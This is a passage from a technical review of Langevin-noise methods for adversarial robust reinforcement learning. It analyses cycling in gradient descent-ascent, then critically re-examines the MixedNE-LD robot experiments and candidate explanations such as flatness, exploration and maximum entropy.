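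2r² − (2/3)(m⁴ + n⁴).

The coupling cancels because it only rotates (m, n) around zero. Since m⁴ + n⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, the distance r from zero grows whenever r² is below 3 and shrinks whenever r² is above 6. The players end up on a cycle between these limits unless they start at zero. When α is large, the cycle is almost a circle, on which m⁴ + n⁴ averages 3r⁴/4. Growth and shrinkage then balance at r² = 4, so the radius is close to 2. Each turn takes about 2π/α.

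Noise could break this cycle by spreading the copies until their average no longer moves much. To see why weak noise fails to do so, consider a copy of the protagonist that is a small distance x from the population's average. This distance follows

dx = (1 − m²)x dt + √(2τ) dB.

When m is near zero, the copies move apart, as they must to reach the equilibrium. When |m| is above 1, they move together. On a circle of radius 2, m² averages 2, so the contraction outweighs the spreading over a full turn. With strong coupling and weak noise, the variance within the population stays close to τ. At τ = 0.01, the copies' standard deviation is about 0.1, one twentieth of the radius of the circle their average travels around.

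Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove this by following the populations one turn at a time. If both populations are tightly concentrated and their averages are near the cycle at the start of a turn, the same bounds hold at its end, so they hold for every later turn. The proof requires a large enough α and a small enough τ, but gives no numerical thresholds.

Their simulations suggest that the conditions need not be extreme. With 500 copies per player and α = 1.5, the populations seemed to settle into a periodic motion at τ = 0.25 and a stationary distribution at τ = 0.5. The copies started off the cycle, spread around points fairly close to zero, so the cycle attracted them. The runs lasted 20 time units, only three to six turns of the noiseless cycle.

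An and Lu's theorem requires much stronger noise. For this game, τ must be at least 1.9, and at τ = 2, α can be at most about 0.01. Meeting the theorem's smoothness condition would also require flattening the quartic terms far from zero. The theorem's conditions are therefore a poor guide to when training starts to circle.

The cycle is compatible with local convergence. Populations that begin close to the equilibrium, with their copies split between the two peaks, settle there, while those that begin as compact groups on the cycle keep circling. The same can happen in a bounded parameter space. *Local exponential stability* explains how to make the payoff periodic so that the cycle occurs on a torus, where Lu's theorem applies at sufficiently unequal speeds.

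A finite population would eventually leave both the cycle and any neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because its average retains a little randomness that can occasionally build up into a large deviation. Nobody has established how a large population divides its time between the cycle and the neighbourhood of the equilibrium in the long run. By contrast, in the traps that Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher studied, the steps and the noise shrink, and a single pair of players can stay trapped for good.

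### When each player's own problem is easy

A companion paper shows that the trouble does not require noise, populations or several peaks. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, considers payoffs that satisfy a two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For the protagonist, it means that for some constant C,

max over θ′ of J(θ′, ω) − J(θ, ω) ≤ C |∂J/∂θ|².

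The left-hand side is how much the protagonist could gain by switching to its best reply. If the slope is zero, this gain is also zero, so the protagonist cannot get stuck at a bad choice against a fixed adversary. The adversary satisfies the corresponding condition. These conditions rule out traps like the curve θω = 0.5 in the previous section.

Mourrat constructs a smooth payoff on a square that meets both conditions and has a single stationary point, the equilibrium at the centre. Near the centre it is

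J(θ, ω) = θω − (γ/2)θ² + (γ/2)ω², with γ ≈ 0.253,

and ascent-descent spirals inwards, with the distance shrinking at the rate γ. Further out, the payoff changes shape and the players follow closed curves instead. They do so from a whole region of starting points. A second version of the example is even strongly convex for the minimising player, and some starts still lead to closed curves.

Noise makes a population converge against any fixed opponent, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition does the same in finite dimensions. Mourrat's example shows why this doesn't guarantee convergence when both players keep moving. The example is also consistent with Lu's result, because a player that moves fast enough faces a nearly fixed opponent.

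Mourrat proves the result in this example only for infinitely small steps, though he expects it to hold for finite ones. The closed curves also neither attract nor repel the players, so a small disturbance moves them to a neighbouring curve, with no tendency to return. The cycle in the game of Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien attracts the players, so it is more robust.

### Why mirror descent still converges

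This is all consistent with the convergence rates that Hsieh and colleagues proved for mirror descent, because those rates concern averages over all rounds. Averaging makes a large difference in the game of Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien, whose value is 0. When the protagonist's copies are all near θ = 2, an adversary that plays −√3 can push the payoff down to about −3.5α. If the protagonist instead draws θ from a random moment on a circle of radius 2, it is guaranteed −0.25 for any α.

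But averaging does not turn the Langevin dynamics into mirror descent. The adversary's average strategy also falls short by 0.25, so the total Nikaidô–Isoda error is 0.5, and further turns around the circle do not reduce it. Mirror descent would reduce it because it changes probabilities directly. It can raise the probability of −√3 as soon as that choice has done well on average, even if all the current probability is near +√3. A Langevin copy has to move to −√3, and it follows only the slope at its current position against the current opponent.

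Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proposed a second algorithm that combines the two kinds of update. Each copy has a position, which follows the gradient without noise, and a weight, which grows or shrinks according to the copy's payoff, as in mirror descent. They proved that the time-averaged populations approach an equilibrium of the original game when the weight updates dominate the position updates. Like mirror descent, this algorithm needs enough copies for some to start near good strategies.

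### From populations to one pair of networks

With one copy per player, the population equations become ascent-descent with Langevin noise, which is effectively MixedNE-LD at K = 1. A single copy responds to one opponent at a time, and the distribution of its positions over a long run need not be the mixed equilibrium. In the game of Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien with weak noise and strong coupling, a single pair stays close to the circle of radius 2 nearly all the time. Sampling θ and ω from a very long run would therefore give the same error of about 0.5, however many samples one takes.

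Finite steps add an error of their own. Take the payoff

J(θ, ω) = θω − θ²/8 + ω²/8,

which is almost the payoff at the centre of Mourrat's example. In the entropy-regularised equilibrium, θ and ω each have a variance of 4τ. A single noisy pair that moves with infinitely small steps reproduces it exactly. If both players take steps of size η at the same time, the variance is instead

2τ / (0.5 − 1.0625η).

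This is 27 per cent too large at η = 0.1 and nearly seven times too large at η = 0.4. From η = 0.47 upwards, the parameters spread without bound. If the coupling term were 10θω, this threshold would be 0.005, because the largest stable step size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the coupling. Below the threshold, the error affects a population much less than a single pair, because only the population's average takes part in the rotation, and the noise in that average has a variance proportional to 1/N.

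The known guarantees are too weak to be useful for neural networks. At ε = 0.001, which is in the range Kamalaruban and colleagues used, τ is one millionth. Even if all payoffs lay between −1 and 1, the factor exp(M/τ) in the theorems of Lu and of Lu and Monmarché would have more than 400,000 digits. The local theorems apply without such a factor, but they require a start near the equilibrium, and a single network is far from any widely spread distribution. Even with many copies, cloning one trained network would produce the kind of compact group that can circle, so starting from independent networks looks safer.

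Practitioners often shrink the noise during training, usually much faster than the cooling theorems allow. If τ is proportional to 1/log t, the temperature falls by 40 per cent between steps 1,000 and 100,000. If ε is instead multiplied by 0.99995 after every step, the temperature falls by a factor of about 20,000 over the same period. From then on, training is close to noiseless ascent-descent and can circle or get stuck in the same ways. Slower cooling could help a large population. In the simulated game, the copies found the equilibrium at τ = 0.5. Local stability suggests that they would stay with it if the temperature then fell slowly to 0.25, even though a fresh start at 0.25 led to the cycle. The cooling theorems do not cover this case, because they apply only to populations with unequal speeds or averaged gradients.

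## What did the experiments on simulated robots find?

Kamalaruban and colleagues found that when mass or friction changed, robots trained with Langevin noise generally earned more reward than those trained without it. The advantage was considerable with a weak learning algorithm and much smaller with a stronger one. The researchers never trained a new adversary against a finished policy, so the experiments do not show whether the noise brought training closer to an equilibrium.

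### The noiseless baseline

A year earlier, Tessler and colleagues had trained robots in both of their games without Langevin noise. They used MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator in robot control research, and added an adversary network to DDPG. The protagonist took N gradient steps for each step the adversary took.

They chose their settings using a single robot, the one-legged hopper. They tried values of δ from 0.01 to 0.2, several values of N, and three ways of exploring: no added noise, noise on the actions, and noise on the network's weights. For each configuration, they trained policies from five random seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. These tests had no adversary, but they set the robot's mass to values not used in training. They compared the results with ordinary DDPG with noise on the weights, the strongest version of DDPG in their experiments.

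In the probabilistic game, performance was best with δ between 0.1 and 0.15 and fell off on either side. The adversary also supplied useful exploration, since this version beat the baseline even with no other exploration noise. Training with the noisy-action game often worked well too, but Tessler and colleagues could not tell how its settings affected performance, and slight changes could alter it radically. They settled on δ = 0.1 for both games, with ten protagonist steps per adversary step in the probabilistic game and one in the noisy-action game. Kamalaruban and colleagues later cited this choice as a recommendation when they used δ = 0.1 in the noisy-action game, although the evidence for it was weaker there than in the probabilistic game.

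Tessler and colleagues then used the same settings on other robots without further tuning. In most tasks, both games produced better policies than DDPG when the mass changed or random actions replaced some of the policy's own. More surprisingly, the policies also earned more reward when nothing disturbed them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that training against an adversary acts as regularisation, discouraging solutions that fit the training conditions too closely.

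Some experiments tested where the gain came from by letting the protagonist act alone during data collection while still using the adversary to compute the updates. In the noisy-action game, most of the gain remained, so it came mainly from the training objective. In the probabilistic game, the gain disappeared unless the adversary also disturbed the robot during data collection.

In another experiment, the adversary received more updates than the protagonist. In theory this should not matter, because the max-min equals the min-max in the probabilistic game, but performance fell. The protagonist received fewer updates in the same training time, which may explain the fall. The stronger adversary may also have pushed training towards a poor solution more quickly. Whatever the cause, the settings that worked best favoured a protagonist that responds well to its current adversary but does not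 necessarily withstand others, as the example with the reward −u² showed.

The main failure was on the inverted pendulum, a task where the robot has to balance a pole. The probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG on this task. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: settings chosen on the hopper may not suit the pendulum, and an adversary that is too strong can make balancing impossible.

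### MixedNE-LD on eight robots

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested MixedNE-LD on eight MuJoCo tasks in the noisy-action game with δ = 0.1. They trained each method for 500,000 time steps from five random seeds and compared MixedNE-LD with two noiseless baselines. The first was gradient ascent-descent with RMSProp, their version of Tessler and colleagues' method. The second was Extra-Adam, which combines extrapolation with the Adam optimiser. The comparison with the first baseline is more direct because MixedNE-LD also used RMSProp. The researchers tuned the noise settings separately for each robot and tried four times as many combinations for MixedNE-LD as for each baseline.

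Kamalaruban and colleagues did all the training at the simulator's standard mass and friction. In the main tests, they changed one of these and measured the reward without an adversary. The appendix adds heat maps in which two conditions, such as mass and friction, vary together. The researchers conclude that MixedNE-LD was more robust than both baselines. They present the results as curves and heat maps, without a table of scores.

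The scale of the rewards affects how to interpret these curves. The table lists the range of the reward axis for each robot in the first version of the paper by Kamalaruban and colleagues, where the mass varied from half to twice its normal value. The last column is based on how the simulator calculates rewards.

| Robot | Reward axis in the mass test | What the rewards mean |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 300 to 900 | staying upright without moving for a whole episode earns about 1,000 |
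| Hopper | 400 to 900 | as for the walker |
| Ant (four legs) | 0 to 600 | as for the walker |
| Half-cheetah | −400 to 1,000 | mostly forward speed; no reward for staying upright |
| Swimmer | 15 to 50 | mostly forward speed |
| Reacher (an arm) | −11 to −7 | a penalty for distance from the target, so closer to 0 is better |
| Humanoid | 100 to 500 | about 5 per step until it falls |
| Inverted pendulum | 500 to 1,000 | 1 per step until the pole falls; 1,000 is perfect |

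Most of these policies were poor. The humanoid typically fell within about 100 of a possible 1,000 steps, whichever method had trained it. The walker, the hopper and the ant earned less than they would have by standing still. In the experiments of Pinto and colleagues, the best walker trained without an adversary earned about 5,400 and the best half-cheetah about 5,100. The gap is large, although the numbers are not directly comparable because those policies came from a different algorithm and training budget.

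With policies this weak, a higher curve may mean that a method learned the task better, not that it made the robot more robust. Suppose one policy earns 800 at normal mass and 500 at double mass, while another earns 450 and 400. A user would prefer the first because it earns more in both conditions, but it loses 300 when the mass doubles, while the second loses only 50. Judging robustness requires both the level of the curve and how far it drops, but Kamalaruban and colleagues discuss only which method scores higher.

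The inverted pendulum is the only task that Kamalaruban and colleagues discuss separately. MixedNE-LD outperformed the baselines there, and they present this as success on a task where the earlier method had failed. However, the failure that Tessler and colleagues described occurred in the probabilistic game, and Kamalaruban and colleagues trained in the noisy-action game. They also tuned each method on the pendulum itself, which removes one of the two explanations for the earlier failure. The result shows an advantage over noiseless training in the same set-up, but not that Langevin noise solved the original problem.

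MixedNE-LD did not do best in every experiment. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Kamalaruban and colleagues, one reviewer asked why it seemed to do worse in some. The researchers' explanation, based on their two-parameter games, is that noise should help when there are many bad stationary points to escape and slightly reduce performance when there are few. This is plausible, but they did not estimate how many such points each robot task has. Without those estimates, the explanation fits both better and worse performance, so the robot results cannot test it.

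### Noise and inner loop at different times

In the two-parameter game, MixedNE-LD escaped the curve of bad stationary points because a long inner loop amplified small random movements. The schedule in the robot experiments never combined strong noise with a long inner loop. In round t, the noise level was the starting level times 0.99995ᵗ, and the number of inner steps K was 1.00001ᵗ, rounded down, with a maximum of 15.

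The noise therefore shrinks about five times as fast, in logarithmic terms, as the inner loop grows. By the time the inner loop reaches K steps, the noise is down to about 1/K⁵ of its initial level:

| Inner steps K | Noise relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1 (first round) | 1 |
| 2 | 1/32 |
| 5 | 1/3,125 |
| 15 | 1/759,375 |

If there is one round per time step, as is usual in DDPG, MixedNE-LD adds its second inner step after about 69,000 rounds and its fifteenth after about 271,000. It therefore starts as noisy ascent-descent and ends as nearly noiseless training with a long inner loop. Over 500,000 rounds, it makes about nine times as many gradient updates as the baselines from the same amount of experience.

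Random batches of data could still supply the small perturbation that a long inner loop then amplifies, but a method with the same inner loop and without Langevin noise would get that perturbation too. The baselines had no inner loop, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the inner loop from that of the Langevin noise.

### Stronger learning algorithms

Kamalaruban and colleagues also built MixedNE-LD into TD3, an improved version of DDPG. DDPG's critic tends to overestimate returns, and the actor learns to exploit the errors. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, updates the actor less often than the critics, and adds a little noise to the actions used to calculate the critics' targets. The researchers again compared MixedNE-LD with ascent-descent and Extra-Adam on all eight robots, this time at δ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and varied mass and friction as before.

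One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Kamalaruban and colleagues observed from the plots' axes that TD3 earned vastly more reward than DDPG. According to the meta-review's summary of the discussion, several reviewers found the improvement from MixedNE-LD "considerably smaller" with TD3. All the reviewers wanted the TD3 results in the main text. The later version includes a figure of them there, but still presents the DDPG results first.

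The TD3 experiments better indicate how much a user would gain from the noise, since few people would choose plain DDPG when TD3 is available. They also suggest that part of the gain with DDPG came from compensating for its unreliability. For example, noise in the weights may stop an actor from settling on an action that the critic wrongly rates highly. TD3's two critics reduce the same problem, which would leave less for the noise to correct. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

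The meta-reviewer also asked for comparisons with stochastic policies and with exploration by adding noise to the weights. For the first request, Kamalaruban and colleagues added a comparison with soft actor-critic (SAC) in the later version. SAC trains its policy without an adversary and rewards it for keeping its actions random as well as for doing the task. They report that MixedNE-LD with TD3 did better than SAC on every robot except the walker.

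This comparison is useful because SAC was a strong standard method in 2020, but it cannot show why MixedNE-LD did better. The two methods differ in whether they train an adversary and where the randomness enters, and MixedNE-LD also returns a deterministic policy. A comparison with weight noise is missing, even though Tessler and colleagues had found weight noise to be the best exploration method for ordinary DDPG. Weight noise perturbs the weights only while collecting experience, so the comparison would have helped to show whether Langevin noise needs to remain in the weights to be useful.

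### A small problem with plain policy gradient

To test MixedNE-LD outside actor-critic methods, Kamalaruban and colleagues designed a problem with a single state variable, a position s between −10 and 10. At each step the policy chooses a movement between −1 and 1. With probability ρ, a random movement replaces the chosen one. The reward depends only on the position:

R(s) = sin(√1.7 s) + cos(√0.3 s) + 3.

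This function has its highest peak, about 4.8, near s = 1. It has lower peaks near −8.8, −3.3 and 6, and also rises towards the right-hand edge. A policy that makes only small improvements can get stuck on one of the lower peaks, a problem that noise is supposed to help with.

The researchers used plain policy gradient, without a critic, to train small networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. They trained the networks at ρ = 0.2 and tested them at values of ρ from 0 to 0.4. Over five seeds, MixedNE-LD was more robust than both baselines, both with an adversary (δ = 0.1) and without one.

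The settings make it doubtful that the noise caused the difference in the version with an adversary. MixedNE-LD used a step size of 0.001, ten times that of either baseline, and a noise level of 0.00001. If a weight's gradient is typically about 1 in size, each update moves the weight by about 0.001, while the noise moves it by about 0.0000004, some 2,000 times less. The rewards average around 3, so discounted returns are near 300, and the gradients may well be larger than 1, in which case the RMSProp scaling would make the noise even smaller. The larger step size is therefore a more likely cause of the difference than the noise.

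### How much five runs can show

Five training runs per method are few for deep reinforcement learning, where the same settings can produce very different policies from different seeds. If two methods have the same standard deviation between runs, a standard t-test at the 5 per cent level with five runs each detects a difference only when their averages are at least about 1.5 standard deviations apart. If the true difference is one standard deviation, the test misses it more than two thirds of the time. Small gaps between the curves are therefore weak evidence about which method is better, whichever one is ahead.

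Running more test episodes does not solve this, because it only measures each finished policy's reward more precisely. Measuring how much the method's results vary requires more training runs. Pinto and colleagues had used 50 runs per task to compare average rewards.

Small advantages on all eight robots would strengthen the case, since they would be unlikely to arise by chance. Checking this requires the average score of each method on each robot. A NeurIPS reviewer of Kamalaruban and colleagues asked for a summary of the average improvement over the baselines and later thanked the researchers for addressing the request, but all ten tables in the later version list settings rather than scores. The meta-reviewer also complained that plots for the same robot used different reward scales, which makes it hard to compare the gains with DDPG and TD3.

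The results also cover only small networks and short training runs with algorithms from 2019 and 2020. Longer training might widen the gap between the methods if noise keeps a policy from getting stuck, or close it if the noiseless methods only needed more time.

### No new adversary for the finished policy

Both papers motivate their methods with a game against an adversary, but neither tests its finished policies against an adversary trained to exploit them. Varying the mass or friction shows how a policy performs under a few conditions that the researchers chose, but exploitability depends on the worst disturbance that the game allows.

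Kamalaruban and colleagues say in their appendix that they tested under "adversarial disturbances", but the heat maps there vary a quantity called noise probability. They built on code from Tessler and colleagues, in whose paper this was the probability that a random action replaced the policy's own. The tests probably used the same random replacement, which is much easier to withstand than an opponent that looks for a weakness.

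Tests with a random adversary or none at all can miss differences in robustness, as the squared-reward game shows. At δ = 0.1, a protagonist that always plays +1 and one that tosses a coin between +1 and −1 both earn 0.81 when the adversary does nothing and about 0.813 when it acts at random. The difference appears only when an adversary has learned to play −1 against the fixed action, which lowers the first protagonist's reward to 0.64.

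The missing test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher would freeze the finished protagonist, train a new adversary against it in the noisy-action game from several random seeds, and record the lowest return. Giving every attack the same amount of training would allow a fair comparison between methods. The lowest return would still be an optimistic estimate of the protagonist's worst-case performance, since training may fail to find the most damaging adversary.

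Exploitability also requires the value of the game, which nobody knows for these robots. Training a new protagonist against the frozen adversary would help, because the value would lie between the two resulting returns if both new players were perfect best replies. Learned replies may fall short of that, so the measured gap between the returns would only be a lower bound on what the two players could gain by deviating.

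In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained new adversaries against their finished policies. The same test would be especially informative for MixedNE-LD because it returns a single, predictable network.

### Later benchmarks and related experiments

The papers' results are hard to combine because each group chose its own robots, ranges of mass and friction, and training times. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RRLS* that robust reinforcement learning had long lacked a standard benchmark, and released a suite of six MuJoCo tasks to serve as one. Running MixedNE-LD on a common suite, with more seeds and a stronger base algorithm, would answer several of the reviewers' objections.

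Hsu and Pajic also use Langevin noise in *Robust Exploration with Adversary via Langevin Monte Carlo*, but they apply it in the probabilistic game, to sample the Q-functions that estimate returns, so that both players explore more effectively. They report consistent gains over their baselines on N-Chain, a small benchmark in which an agent moves along a chain of states, and on a simulated deep-brain-stimulation task, including when feedback arrives late. These results are encouraging for Langevin noise as an exploration tool, but they do not replicate the robot results, because the noise acts on a different part of the algorithm and the protagonist in this game never needs to randomise.

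## Does the robustness come from the equilibrium or from the noise itself?

Kamalaruban and colleagues also ran MixedNE-LD without an adversary. They set δ to 0, so that the robot executes the protagonist's action unchanged, and K to 1, which removes the inner loop. This leaves ordinary DDPG with Langevin noise in the actor's updates. Without an opponent, there is no mixed equilibrium to approximate. Yet they report that when the mass changed, these policies performed at least as well as policies trained without noise, including those trained with an adversary.

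Kamalaruban and colleagues reported this result in the abstract of the paper's first version, from February 2020, and wrote that the variant without an adversary "is preferred in practice" because it needs less computation. In the November version, they moved the experiment to an appendix and dropped the plots that showed training with and without an adversary on the same axes.

The heat maps in the first version also suggest that the adversary made little difference on most robots. Their reward scales, which cover all three training methods, end at 900 with an adversary and 800 without one for the walker, at 600 and 550 for the hopper, and at 500 and 800 for the ant. These limits are only a rough guide because they show just the best scores under any condition.

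The experiment shows that noise can help without a game, but it does not show that the adversary is useless. Kamalaruban and colleagues tuned the noise for each robot but kept δ at 0.1, and they warn that too large a δ can make policies generalise worse. The tests also did not measure exploitability.

### The objective without an opponent

In the version without an adversary, the protagonist's distribution p maximises the expected return plus an entropy bonus:

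∫ p(θ) J(θ) dθ + λH(p).

This is the protagonist's half of the entropy-regularised game, with λ as the temperature and no opponent. The best p is therefore

p*(θ) ∝ exp(J(θ)/λ),

and Langevin updates with noise level ε sample from it at λ = ε².

If λ is zero, there is no opponent, so no mixture of policies can beat its best member. The best distribution then puts all its probability on the best θ. The noise must therefore help in some way other than by producing a mixture, either by improving the search for a good θ or by steering it towards policies that tolerate change.

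Kamalaruban, Tekin and colleagues (2019) had already used the same objective for exploration in *Reinforcement Learning with Langevin Dynamics*. They lowered the temperature in proportion to t^(−1/4), a 38-fold reduction over their 2 million training steps. The later robot experiments cooled far more quickly, with the noise level halving about every 14,000 rounds. The temperature is the square of the noise level, so it fell by a factor of about 10²¹ over 500,000 rounds. The finished policy is therefore not a sample from p* at any useful temperature.

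### Which comparisons are fair

Among the robot comparisons, only the one without an adversary gives the noisy and noiseless methods the same number of updates. The table assumes one round per time step.

| Method | Adversary | Protagonist updates | Settings tried per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNE-LD | yes | 4.7 million | 24 |
| Noiseless ascent-descent | yes | 0.5 million | 6 |
| DDPG with Langevin noise | no | 0.5 million | 24 |
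| DDPG without Langevin noise | no | 0.5 million | 6 |

The figure of 4.7 million follows from the schedule for the inner loop. The loop reaches k steps after about 100,000 × log k rounds, up to the maximum of 15, so the total is

15 × 500,000 − 100,000 × log(15!) ≈ 4.7 million.

Every inner step also updates the critic, and a more accurate critic could improve the policy even without Langevin noise or the equilibrium.

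The two rows without an adversary avoid this problem, but the difference in tuning still affects them. The 24 settings combine four levels of Langevin noise with the same six levels of action noise used for the baselines. Even if every setting were equally good, the best of 24 noisy averages would tend to look better than the best of six. The expected gap is about 0.7 standard errors if the same runs are used for both tuning and reporting. That is too small to explain a large difference between methods, but it matters when the curves are close and each average comes from five runs.

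The comparison on the small problem with plain policy gradient is unequal in a different way. Without an adversary, the best setting for the noisy method used ten inner steps, and its pseudocode collects new experience at each one. If the 5,000 training steps that Kamalaruban and colleagues report are rounds of the outer loop, the noisy method had about ten times as much experience as the baselines. So only the robot experiments provide a comparison with equal computation.

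### How much noise the robots received

The noise level that worked best varied a thousandfold between robots. The table shows the starting level, ε, that Kamalaruban and colleagues selected for each.

| Robot | With an adversary | Without an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Ant | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Swimmer | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
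| Reacher | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Humanoid | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Whether these levels are large depends on the gradients. After the RMSProp scaling, the gradient moves a weight by about 0.0001 per update. If the weight's gradient is typically of size g, the noise moves it by about

0.014ε/√g.

The noise is the larger of the two when g is below 20,000ε². At ε = 0.01 this threshold is 2, so the noise may well dominate early training for many weights. At ε = 0.00001 it is 0.000002, so the noise is negligible unless the gradients are extremely small.

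With an adversary, MixedNE-LD did best on the swimmer with the lowest available Langevin noise and an action noise of 0.4, the same action noise as noiseless ascent-descent. The two methods then differed mainly in the inner loop and the number of updates, so any advantage of MixedNE-LD on this robot probably came from those. Without an adversary, MixedNE-LD also did best on the hopper with the lowest Langevin noise. It had no inner loop in that case, so it was almost the same as the baseline.

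The selected noise levels also change erratically when the adversary is removed, rising a thousandfold for the swimmer and falling a hundredfold for the hopper. Training with and without the adversary may need such different amounts of noise, but with five runs per setting, this pattern could also arise by chance if the noise level hardly affects performance.

Even at the highest level, most of the noise comes very early. Because its variance halves about every 7,000 rounds, half of the total variance arrives in the first 1.4 per cent of training. If the gradients did not pull a weight back, all the noise of a run without an adversary would move it by about

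1.15ε/√g.

That is about 0.01 for ε = 0.01 and g = 1, and about 0.1 for g = 0.01. So any explanation of the benefit must allow for an early disturbance that still affects the policy after hundreds of thousands of updates with almost no noise.

### Flat regions of the return

One possible explanation for the robustness is that noise leads training to flat maxima, where the return falls only slightly if the weights change. Kamalaruban and colleagues point to this idea when they cite work on Entropy-SGD to explain the robust behaviour of their objective.

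The distribution p* does favour flat maxima. Suppose the return near a maximum of height h is h − k|x|²/2, where x is the change in the weights and k is the curvature. With d weights, the probability around this maximum is proportional to

exp(h/λ) (2πλ/k)^(d/2).

A lower but flatter maximum can therefore have more probability than a higher, sharper one. With 5,000 weights and λ = 0.0001, the highest starting temperature in the robot experiments, a maximum with a quarter of the curvature has more probability if its return is less than 0.35 lower. At a hundredth of that temperature, the limit is 0.0035. A walker can earn a discounted return of up to about 100 just by staying upright, so the preference for flatter maxima would matter only between policies with nearly equal returns. It also requires that training has time to move between the maxima.

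There is better evidence that flatness, once achieved, makes a policy robust. Lee and Yoon argue for this in their 2025 paper *Flat reward in policy parameter space implies robust reinforcement learning*. Suppose every small change in action can be produced by some small change in the weights. If none of those weight changes reduces the return much, then the action changes cannot reduce it much either. For example, a controller with one weight θ might output the action θs. In the state s = 2, changing θ by up to 0.1 produces every change in action up to 0.2, so a return that is flat over that range of θ is also flat over that range of actions.

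*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the proof to a reward that depends on a single state and action. It assumes the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with fixed spread, and that weight changes can move the mean action in any direction. To first order, the action changes that the policy tolerates are then at most as large as the tolerated weight changes multiplied by the norm of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly actions respond to weights.

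Extending this to a robot that acts a thousand times per episode is harder. One change of weights alters the actions in all states together, while an adversary can choose a different disturbance at every step. The walker has six motors, so an adversary chooses 6,000 torques in a full episode, while the walker's actor network in the robot experiments has about 5,700 weights. Weight changes therefore cannot reproduce every sequence of small disturbances, and a policy that is flat in its weights could still be vulnerable to a particular sequence.

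The experimental evidence is encouraging. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) summarises Lee and Yoon's finding as greater robustness to uncertainty in actions, states and rewards. It applies sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks parameters that still perform well after a small harmful change, to the training of language models. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) also reports that policies in wide minima generalise better and are more robust when conditions fluctuate. (Papers that minimise a loss speak of minima where those that maximise a return speak of maxima.)

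None of these results shows that Langevin noise produced flat maxima in the robot experiments, but that would be easy to check. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) measures flatness by adding random changes of increasing size to a finished policy's weights and recording its success rate. Its own method, which trains language-model agents to tolerate such changes, generally produced more robust policies than the alternatives. But storing each weight in only four bits reduced every method's success rate to below 10% on WebShop, a simulated shopping task. For MixedNE-LD, one could apply the same random changes to policies trained with and without noise and see which lose reward faster as the changes grow.

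Such plots need careful reading, because equally good policies can have different curvatures. Suppose a controller outputs vws in state s and its return is −(vw − 1)². The weights v = w = 1 and the weights v = 10, w = 0.1 both define the optimal policy. They produce the same action in every state, so they are equally robust to a heavier load, but the return's greatest curvature is about 50 times as high for the second pair. Scaling the random changes to the size of each weight, as the plots for language-model agents do, removes this particular difference.

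### Exploration during training

A noisy policy also tries more behaviours, so it may find better ones and train its critic on more states. This would help when the robot's mass changes, because a heavier robot drifts into states it rarely visits at normal mass.

Action noise affects only the collection of experience, as does parameter-space noise, which Plappert and colleagues proposed in 2017 to aid exploration by perturbing the weights. Langevin noise stays in the weights and accumulates until the gradients pull the weights back.

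In their 2019 experiments, Kamalaruban and colleagues tested Langevin noise directly as a method of exploration. They added it to TD3 on six robots and compared it with action noise and parameter-space noise, with five runs for each method. Langevin noise combined with a little action or parameter noise matched or beat both conventional methods on all six robots. On the ant, every version with Langevin noise made progress and neither conventional method did.

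These tests used the standard robots, without changes in mass or friction. They suggest that the noise improves learning in general. Policies trained with the noise may therefore do better under changed conditions because they learned the task better. This is especially plausible because most of the policies in the later DDPG experiments had learned their tasks poorly.

Langevin noise was not enough by itself, and adding noise to the actions or weights during data collection improved performance considerably. This suggests that noise in the updates does something that noise in data collection does not, such as helping the actor leave a poor solution. If the benefit came only from exploring more states, either kind of noise should largely substitute for the other.

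The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the plots, because the new method again got more tuning. The researchers tried 42 settings for each combined version and seven for each conventional method. They also note that their networks had two layers of 64 units, compared with layers of 400 and 300 in the original TD3 work, which may be why the conventional methods failed on the ant. Larger networks might have removed the most striking difference.

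### Maximum-entropy training

The third candidate comes from the one-player objective's similarity to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions random. That bonus can be equivalent to training against an adversary, for example in a problem with a single decision.

Suppose a policy π chooses among n actions with rewards r(a), and an adversary may subtract an amount c(a) from each reward. The adversary has a budget: the average of exp(c(a)/α) over the n actions must not exceed 1. It can therefore take a lot from one action only by taking less from the others or even adding to them. The policy's worst expected reward is then

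E[r] + αH(π) − α log n.

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the worst case means maximising expected reward plus α times the entropy. With two actions and α = 1, the adversary can reduce the expected reward of a policy that always chooses the same action by log 2, or about 0.69, but it can't reduce that of a policy that chooses each action half the time.

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Eysenbach and Levine proved results of this kind for whole control tasks. The results cover certain changes in the reward and dynamics, and training uses no adversary network.

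These guarantees do not apply to MixedNE-LD's finished policies. Its entropy bonus applies to the distribution over weights, not to the actions, and the bonus's coefficient falls almost to zero during training. The finished policy is deterministic, so it would lose the full 0.69 in the two-action decision.

Entropy might still have helped earlier in training. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work in which entropy smoothed the optimisation landscape and reduced the number of local optima, and maximum-entropy solutions lay in flat minima. If entropy over weights has a similar effect, this explanation overlaps with the one based on flatness.

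### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The robot experiments never tested zero Langevin noise with the inner loop. The tuning grid included zero for action noise, but its lowest level of Langevin noise was 0.00001. In the first version of the paper, Kamalaruban and colleagues varied the averaging weight β and used one, two or five inner steps on the half-cheetah, but every run was a version of MixedNE-LD. A noiseless run with five inner steps would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra updates.

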